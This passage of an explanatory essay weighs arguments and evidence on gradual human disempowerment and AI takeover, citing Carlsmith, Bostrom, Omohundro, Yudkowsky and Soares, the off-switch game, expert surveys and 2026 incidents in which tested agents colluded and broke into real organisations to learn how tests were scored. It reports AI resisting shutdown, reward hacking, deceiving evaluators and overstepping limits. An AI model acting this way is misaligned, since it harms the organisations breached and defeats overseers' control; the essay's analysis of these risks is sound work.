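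The best reply is that the screenwriters won because studios needed scripts, and the farmers who gave way did so because they needed labourers at harvest time. If machines could do the work, a strike would save an employer money. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, also expect machines to help governments contain a revolt. This reply is convincing for late in the process, but much less so for early on, when people still have labour to withhold. Resistance therefore has a good chance of working if it comes early, but people would then have to fight over losses that still looked small.

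Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's government keeps tight control of its economy, so neither has to copy the United States. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that cautious countries would fall behind. If one bloc grew by 3% a year and a rival of the same initial size grew by 10%, the rival's economy would be 3.7 times as large after 20 years. But small countries survive beside much larger ones today, so falling behind would not by itself cost people their influence at home, though it would if the larger bloc used its size to dictate terms.

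Conflict might harm people even if it stopped the machines. Jedlička imagines societies splitting between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has displaced. Fear of superhuman machines could cause such an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone had built them.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around the motors. Adoption is even slower in hospitals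 and other places where errors can kill.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, so that people stay in control even when machines do most of the tasks. They also expect poor control to hurt companies. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street and California suspended the company's permit.

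Their argument is strong against anyone who expects gradual disempowerment within a few years merely because AI models are improving quickly. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026. Faster progress in the models does not refute a claim about adoption, but it does make the claim harder to defend, because a system that can learn a job without anyone reorganising the office removes one of the main causes of delay.

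A critic can reply that time helps only if people use it. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden takeover, and the process might still take just a few years. A longer process is also dangerous because people may not see it happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how human control of armies could shrink in steps too small to notice until commanders had already given up their authority.

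Companies also lose business for only some of the harm they do. Cruise suffered because everyone could see what its car had done. When an insurer replaces its clerks with machines, voters lose a little leverage over the government, but the insurer's customers notice only lower premiums. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect safe products than to expect people to keep their influence.

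### Would honest assistants warn people?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, doubts that everyone could lose power if the alignment problem were solved. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that a few countries and companies would control the leading systems. Their leaders could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where present policies were heading. If they learned that they would lose power themselves, they would have strong reason to change course. A few dozen people could reach an agreement, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish anyone who broke it. This addresses the problem of the ten insurers, because assistants could help negotiate the agreement that the owners need.

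Davidson also thinks people would keep their influence over money and culture. Owners of capital would receive the income that machines earned, and aligned machines could invest it for them. Audiences could choose stories that did them good, since they would see others suffer from bad choices and avoid copying them.

Kulveit replied that these protections depend on one another. Income from capital is safe only while a state enforces property rights, so citizens have to rely more on the state just as they lose influence over it. Audiences are a weak check on culture because culture shapes what audiences want.

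He also asked whom the government's machines would obey. If they served the state as an institution, its leaders might end up approving whatever the machines proposed. He compared this to the British monarchy, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name but the King no longer decides how to spend it. If the machines obeyed the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship.

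English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. But no monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708, even though nobody has abolished the veto. People can evidently keep a formal power for centuries after losing the practical ability to use it.

Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. The companies gradually stop offering blunt advice because it makes them look bad. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to agree on a remedy, and one country's AI could not verify another's without inspecting secret training data. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He guessed that an extreme concentration of power or a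 catastrophe from misaligned machines is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved.

The dispute is therefore partly about who would lose. Davidson accepts that market competition and cultural change could disempower most people and leave a small elite in charge, even if nobody set out to grab power. Whether that elite kept its power would hardly matter to a cleaner who owns no shares and holds no government office. A minister's AI adviser would do nothing for her, and an adviser of her own would have no way to influence decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that could represent their interests at machine speed, but this would help only if institutions had to listen to the delegates.

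### How could anyone tell?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that machines make, the share of popular content that machines produce, and AI's role in drafting laws. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to collect such indicators. They can show that machines are doing more, but not that people have less say. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all her code may be able to build things she could never have built alone.

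*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests a more direct test: send human overseers decisions they ought to reject and see whether they approve them. Suppose an auditor slips 100 wrongly rejected claims into an insurer's review queue every year. If the reviewers correct 80 of them in one year and only 20 four years later, the review has become a formality, regardless of the company's rules. The auditor should count corrections because a reviewer may notice an error but leave it alone for fear of blame.

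Political influence is harder to measure, but Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) attempted it by comparing 1,779 proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002 with the wishes of average citizens, rich citizens and interest groups. They found that average citizens' wishes had almost no effect on policy after accounting for what the rich and the interest groups wanted. Critics answered that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. Repeating the study every few years, with the positions of AI companies included, would show whether voters' influence was falling, whatever its level today.

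| What to measure | Sign that people are losing influence | State of measurement in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that human overseers correct | The share falls over the years | One-off experiments, for example with doctors |
| Public revenue from people's wages and spending | The share falls while AI companies pay more | Tax statistics exist but do not separate out AI |
| Policies that voters want and AI companies oppose | Governments adopt fewer of them | No known study |
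| Time an office needs to resume work without AI | It rises from days to months or years | No known regular tests |

Movement in the opposite direction would suggest that the process was stopping. The claim that the loss of influence is permanent depends most on how long an office would need to resume work without AI, because people who can still take a task back have not lost it for good.

Sharma and colleagues have come closest to measuring a trend. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, but people's trust in AI may have changed, or different people may have started rating conversations. The data also cover only effects on individual users, not people's influence over institutions.

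None of these measures alone would show that a loss in one domain causes losses in the others. Researchers could test this by comparing countries or regions to see whether governments that come to rely on AI companies for revenue later pass fewer rules those companies oppose. No one appears to have done so, and in 2026 few governments, if any, rely on AI companies heavily enough for a useful comparison.

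## Could the machines themselves take control?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would seize decisive power against human wishes. This could happen only if some machines did not do what their owners wanted, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if all of them did. The usual argument for the risk of a takeover starts from machines with ordinary goals, so nobody would have to design a machine to seek power.

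### How an ordinary goal could lead to a takeover

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a goal, can go with almost any goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind, though people often assume it would. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. A more intelligent version would be better at losing and would still not try to win. The thesis is only that such combinations are possible. In practice, intelligent machines might still tend to have decent goals, perhaps because they learn so much from human writing.

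The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if somebody switches it off, and it could play better with more computers. Unless its designers take precautions, he wrote, it will resist being switched off and try to break into other machines to copy itself. Russell makes the same point with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that survival, money and computers are useful for almost any goal. The reasoning applies only to systems that plan actions in the real world. A chess program on a phone considers only moves on the board, so it doesn't resist being closed.

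A machine's pursuit of resources might be welcome if people shared its goal. But engineers cannot simply write a goal into a modern AI system. They reward behaviour they like, and the system may learn a different goal from the one they intended. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

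A machine may learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to run right, not to reach the coin.

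Researchers noticed both failures easily. A system that could plan might be harder to catch, because behaving well in tests would help it get deployed, whatever its goal. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but would require fairly specific conditions. The system would need goals that extended beyond the test, and its developers would have to miss the deception while looking for it.

The argument also assumes that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable system. Russell points to gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on people for their survival. Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but inconclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the machines they build, while apes could not influence how humans evolved. In an AFP report carried by Gulf News, Russell said that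 a superintelligence might spread new diseases, provoke a nuclear war or do something that people could not foresee. He stressed that he did not fear this from current systems, and that human misuse was the greater risk over the next year or two.

### The case for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California make the much stronger claim, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like present methods will kill everyone.

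Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting things like sweet food and sex rather than as many descendants as possible. They then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained machine to have goals that are just as hard to predict from its training. Very few of those goals would be best served by keeping people alive. Even a machine that did not hate people would have a reason to get rid of them, because they would be using land and energy that it could use for something else.

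They also think engineers would get only one attempt. Engineers have made aircraft safer by studying crashes. With superintelligence, they could test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the first failure on a stronger system might leave nobody to learn from it.

The point about testing is the strongest part of the book's case, because it would matter even if alignment were only moderately difficult. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because engineers can look for unwanted goals during training and change the training, and nothing in evolution did this. Carlsmith made this objection to Soares in an earlier exchange, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The conclusion that everyone would die also depends on the machine caring nothing for people. A machine that cared even slightly might leave them the Earth, which holds a tiny share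 of the galaxy's matter and energy.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk of a takeover by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best people at work that brings power | 65% | 65% |
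| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

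He gave a 20% chance that the incentives would be weak, mainly because specialised systems that do not plan might do most jobs well enough. He thought that smaller accidents might prompt people to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Modest changes to the probabilities change the result considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. It would be hard to show that 65% is a better estimate than 55% or 75% for any of these premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Reviewers who used his framework reached answers that differed by a factor of about a million, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related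 catastrophes are out of control too*.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In 2025 he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He gave no date by which this might happen, and the estimate does not depend on the six premises, so it isn't a direct update of the earlier figure.

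Soares objects to multiplying the probabilities of separate premises, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six, whatever the subject. He showed that the same method can also make catastrophe look likely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%), and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

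Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so they are not requirements, but a takeover does require that somebody builds the machines and that people fail to stop them. His reply addresses the example but not the complaint about hesitation. Carlsmith himself warns that when people judge the later premises, they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones are true. If machines had already caused a trillion dollars of damage and nobody had fixed the problem, governments would probably be coping badly, and complete failure would be more likely than it seems today. He also treats his figure as a lower bound, since a takeover could happen even if one of his premises were false.

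Soares gave his own numbers for a three-premise version that Carlsmith had included in an appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares expects such systems considerably sooner than Carlsmith does, but their results differ almost entirely because they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's 85% and changed nothing else, his result would rise only from 4.6% to 6%.

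Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in the AFP report. They are certainly weak forecasts, because there have been no past takeovers to check them against. They are more useful for finding which step two people disagree about.

### Losing control without dying out

The disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth premise need not mean that anyone dies. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of it:

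- **Domination** means that machines have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and benefit.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

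Each can happen without the others. Machines that used force only to keep people away from advanced computers might dominate people without incapacitating them. If machines covered the farmland with solar panels, people could starve even if no machine ever gave them an order. If machines settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to people, humanity would be disenfranchised on a galactic scale but could live as well as before. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could also lose their influence without any seizure of power.

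Machines could gain power without people losing any, in the same way that a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential while other people become more able to live as they like. Bales thinks the risk of machines taking control depends largely on how far their goals extend. A system that has one minute to advise on a single share trade has little use for the rest of the world, but a system meant to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more of the world's resources.

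Domination also requires machines that are capable enough to overpower people, but not so capable that they have nothing to gain from human work or to fear from human resistance. Even then they might do better by trading with people, just as countries often gain more from trade than from war. Machines that took resources for themselves could harm people without any of these conditions. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

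Extinction is harder to cause than any of the three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live across the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt to almost any disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why people could not stop the disaster, adapt to it or survive it. The best explanation is that the machines would keep acting against the survivors. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. A machine that still had a use for the land, or still saw the survivors as a threat, might continue until nobody was left.

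### What AI agents did in 2026

Before 2026, most of the evidence for unintended behaviour came from games and laboratory tests. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

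METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test scored them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

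These incidents are strong evidence that capable agents can do real damage their developers did not intend. Hundreds of them can work together on it, and the victim may find out before the developer does. The July attack also fits Omohundro's reasoning, at least loosely, because knowing how a test is scored would help an agent with almost any task in it, and the break-in seems to have been a way to find that out.

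These incidents are much weaker evidence of a drive for power. The agents were taking hacking tests, so their developers had asked them to break into computers, though not those ones. In a misconfigured test, a model might attack a real organisation because it mistakes the organisation for part of the exercise. An interest in the scoring is also a narrow goal in Bales's sense, since it would normally end with the test. Agents that kept their access after finishing a task, hid it and used it for unrelated purposes would be better evidence of a general tendency to seek power. METR's findings about motive do not suggest such a tendency.

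*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to set and achieve goals. When OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, nearly everyone else went about their lives as before. The paper notes that people often assume the first kind of loss leads to the second but don't explain how. It adds that people can lose control even if no machine gains it. If agents accidentally disabled a country's payment systems for a month, many people would struggle to buy food.

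### Would a machine seek power at all?

LeCun has long argued that machines would have no reason to want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun wrote that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They said this wish evolved in social animals that competed with one another, a history machines don't share. Bales notes that LeCun has since called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

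This objection works against films in which robots resent their makers, but not against Omohundro's argument, in which the chess robot has no wish to dominate anybody. The appeal to evolution is also less reassuring for language models, because they learn by imitating people, who did evolve to compete.

LeCun made a stronger point in an online debate with Russell in 2019. He wrote that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Bales's distinction between narrow and broad goals supports him. But companies may want broad goals. A firm that replaces its chief executive with a machine will want profits every year, so it would not buy one that stopped pursuing them after one good quarter.

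Russell agrees that machines need safeguards and has proposed one, which he and colleagues analysed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Under his proposal, a machine would be uncertain what its owner wants and would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence about her wishes. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan would benefit its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10.

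- If it goes ahead without asking, the expected benefit is 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, the benefit is 0.
- If it lets her decide, and she stops only the bad plan, the expected benefit is 6.

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for a person does best by letting her switch it off. But if it becomes certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by letting her decide. If it also thinks she often makes mistakes, it does better by ignoring her. A superintelligence might well conclude that it understood her interests better than she did, so the off switch could fail as a safeguard when she needed it most.

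### Could machines improve fast enough?

Many accounts of a takeover assume that Good's intelligence explosion would happen too quickly for anyone to respond. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that its supporters have not given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

He points out that ideas usually become harder to find. By one estimate he cites, doubling the number of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. More computing power also brings diminishing returns. Chess programs, for example, have improved steadily only because their computing power has multiplied again and again. Bottlenecks slow progress as well. Suppose developing a new AI system takes nine months of research and three months of building and running the hardware. If a machine did the research instantly,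 development would still take three months, so it could be no more than four times faster unless the hardware stage sped up too.

Thorstad argues convincingly against treating an intelligence explosion as the natural result of building AGI. His case does less to weaken the takeover argument, because machines could become dangerous without improving quickly. Carlsmith deliberately puts little weight on rapid self-improvement. Soares does not rely strongly on AI speeding up research before the first dangerous system exists, though he expects that a system that escaped control could soon become more dangerous by improving itself.

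Slower progress would still lower the risk, because people would see more failures in time to correct them. If that halved the 40% probability Carlsmith gives for a disaster growing to disempower humanity, his total would fall to 2.6%. Soares doubts that people would use the time well and cites the coronavirus as a warning on this scale. The pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to one estimate Carlsmith mentions, which is sixteen times the damage in his fourth premise.

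### Could a machine act on the world?

To take control, a machine would need money, equipment and people's cooperation as well as intelligence, and it would have to obtain them without anyone stopping it. Banks check their customers' identities, and laboratories can refuse suspicious orders. Experiments also take time however fast the scientist thinks, because a cell culture, for example, still has to grow.

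Soares considers these obstacles minor. A system with an internet connection could pay people to do physical work without meeting them, and he expects a deep enough understanding of biology to lead to new technologies that could overpower everyone. Carlsmith is less sure, and finds takeover stories harder to tell without advanced biotechnology, microscopic machines and unlimited hacking. New technologies also tend to improve in stages. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years to develop one that could cross the Atlantic. People would probably see early, clumsy versions of a dangerous technology too, unless a machine developed it in secret.

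Other machines could also help people resist. Bales suggests that if no system is far ahead of the rest, people could ally with some systems against others, which would make an attempted takeover risky. But about 700 agents joined the July attack, so separate machines might also cooperate against people. Those agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, though, and systems from rival companies might be less likely to cooperate.

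For now, the strongest physical obstacle to a takeover is probably that machines depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. A system that killed everybody in 2026 would soon lose its electricity. A machine that planned well would therefore wait until robots could do this work, which would give people time to find out what it was doing. But companies already have commercial reasons to automate power stations and factories, and this protection will weaken as they do.

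## Which concerns do experts and the public rate highest?

Many people worry more about their jobs than about a takeover that kills everyone, though the takeover would be the worst harm a machine could do. They don't necessarily disagree with people who fear extinction, because the "most serious" risk can mean the most probable, harmful, worrying or urgent, and one person may rank risks differently on each measure. Surveys about AI also measure different things, so their rankings can differ without contradicting one another.

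### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts estimated the harm only from risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

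For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something as grave as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The severity score is the average level.

Three risks tied for the highest score, 3.49, on the assumption that companies and governments do nothing new: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; and a race between developers. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI that is good at things like deception, hacking or copying itself, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

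Risks with nearly equal scores can have very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, and another gives them 0, 10, 45, 35 and 10. Both experts' scores average 3.45, but the first thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as the second does. The panel's average estimates of the chance of catastrophe were as follows.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing new is done | With cost-effective safeguards |
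|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Race between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With cheap safeguards in place, two other risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The panel therefore judged unemployment and unequal ownership at least as likely as misaligned machines to end in catastrophe. A two-point gap between averages of guesses means little, but these experts clearly did not consider the economic harms minor.

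Loss of human agency and the devaluation of human effort are the closest items to disempowerment and loss of purpose, and both came out between 5% and 10% with safeguards. The scale probably understates them, because its ten areas of harm include deaths, money, rights and privacy but not skill, purpose or companionship. An expert who expected millions of people to feel useless by 2030 had no obvious place to record that. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change.

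The experts also picked the three risks that worried them most. If they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8%, concentration of power on 23.5%, disinformation on 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality on 21.6% each. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th for severity, which suggests that some experts cared about harms the severity scale did not capture.

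The definition of catastrophe is a big reason the estimated chances are so high. An AI accident that cost as much as Hurricane Katrina, more than $100 billion, would count. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing new was done. These figures can't simply be added up, because one event could easily count under several headings. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more if the risks were independent, but the researchers did not ask for an overall figure.

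The estimates are opinions, not observed frequencies. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also worry about them more than other experts do. The estimates cover the next five years, so they apply to present-day AI and its near successors as much as to superhuman machines. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

### What AI researchers worry about

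The longest-running surveys of AI researchers cover a more distant future. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next were manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups building powerful tools (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their people (73%), and growing inequality (71%).

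Several of the remaining scenarios describe harms that could happen without anyone intending them. In one, the automation of nearly all work leaves most people economically powerless. In another, it leaves people struggling to find meaning in their lives. In a third, people spend less time with each other because they spend more with machines. None of these made the top five, but more than 30% of researchers thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

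The order had hardly changed by the end of 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round. False information led again with 83%, followed by manipulation of public opinion with 77%. Dangerous groups, authoritarian control and inequality each got 69% to 72%. Powerful AI with badly set goals got 46%, and AI that causes a catastrophe 43%.

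A high score could mean that a scenario seems very likely, very harmful or both. Deepfakes already exist, so a researcher might well rank them first while believing that an AI takeover would do far more damage. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which scenario researchers most want to prevent.

The closest thing to a measure of urgency is a question about what speed of AI development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. Of those asked, 34% chose faster, 29% the present speed and 34% slower. Researchers agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it. These answers predate the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026, and some researchers may have changed their minds since.

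A small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews, a technology news site, suggests that a majority still does not want to slow AI development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. Most thought the main dangers were how people use AI and its effects on society. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, although 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

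### What a 10% chance of extinction means

The most quoted result from the AI Impacts surveys is researchers' estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the latest round, the median estimate was 10%. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five answers of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55% have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%.

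The question covers both extinction and outcomes that respondents consider equally bad. A researcher who expects everyone to live comfortably but permanently lose all influence could answer 90% if she thought this as bad as extinction. The result therefore doesn't distinguish concern about a takeover that kills people from concern about the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues.

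The median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but concern may have grown only slightly. People favor round numbers, so the median can jump this much when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51% across three versions of the question.

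Critics object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes their complaint that the question encourages people to treat extinction as a serious possibility and draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Some of AI Impacts' funding has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and gives extinction high priority. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, one about "extremely bad outcomes" in general. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

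That addresses the concern about exact wording, but all four versions may still put the idea of doom into people's heads. An open question avoids this. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. If researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about a third instead of half, which is still far too many to dismiss as a fringe. The survey also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws participants from.

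Researchers who build AI may not know much about the arguments for a takeover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may have dismissed arguments they had never heard, or they may not have read about the subject because they found it unconvincing.

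### Do good forecasters agree?

People with strong forecasting records have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, their estimates were about 0.4% and 3%.

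The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them, but it comes from questions about elections, wars and economies over months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. The weakness in the experts' forecasts is that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks.

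The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in spring 2023 to find out why people disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that hardly anyone had changed their mind after weeks of discussion. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was then about 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics.

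The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, rather than whether it ever could.

The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts are now old. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AI to do most eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Some superforecasters have probably raised their estimates of the risk since the tournament. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its newer panel has since revisited the risk of a catastrophe that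 kills more than a tenth of humanity.

Readers can easily misunderstand such forecasts. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but was corrected after a reader complained. The two are different, just as expecting 23% of voters to support a party is different from giving that party a 23% chance of winning.

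### Two well-known estimates

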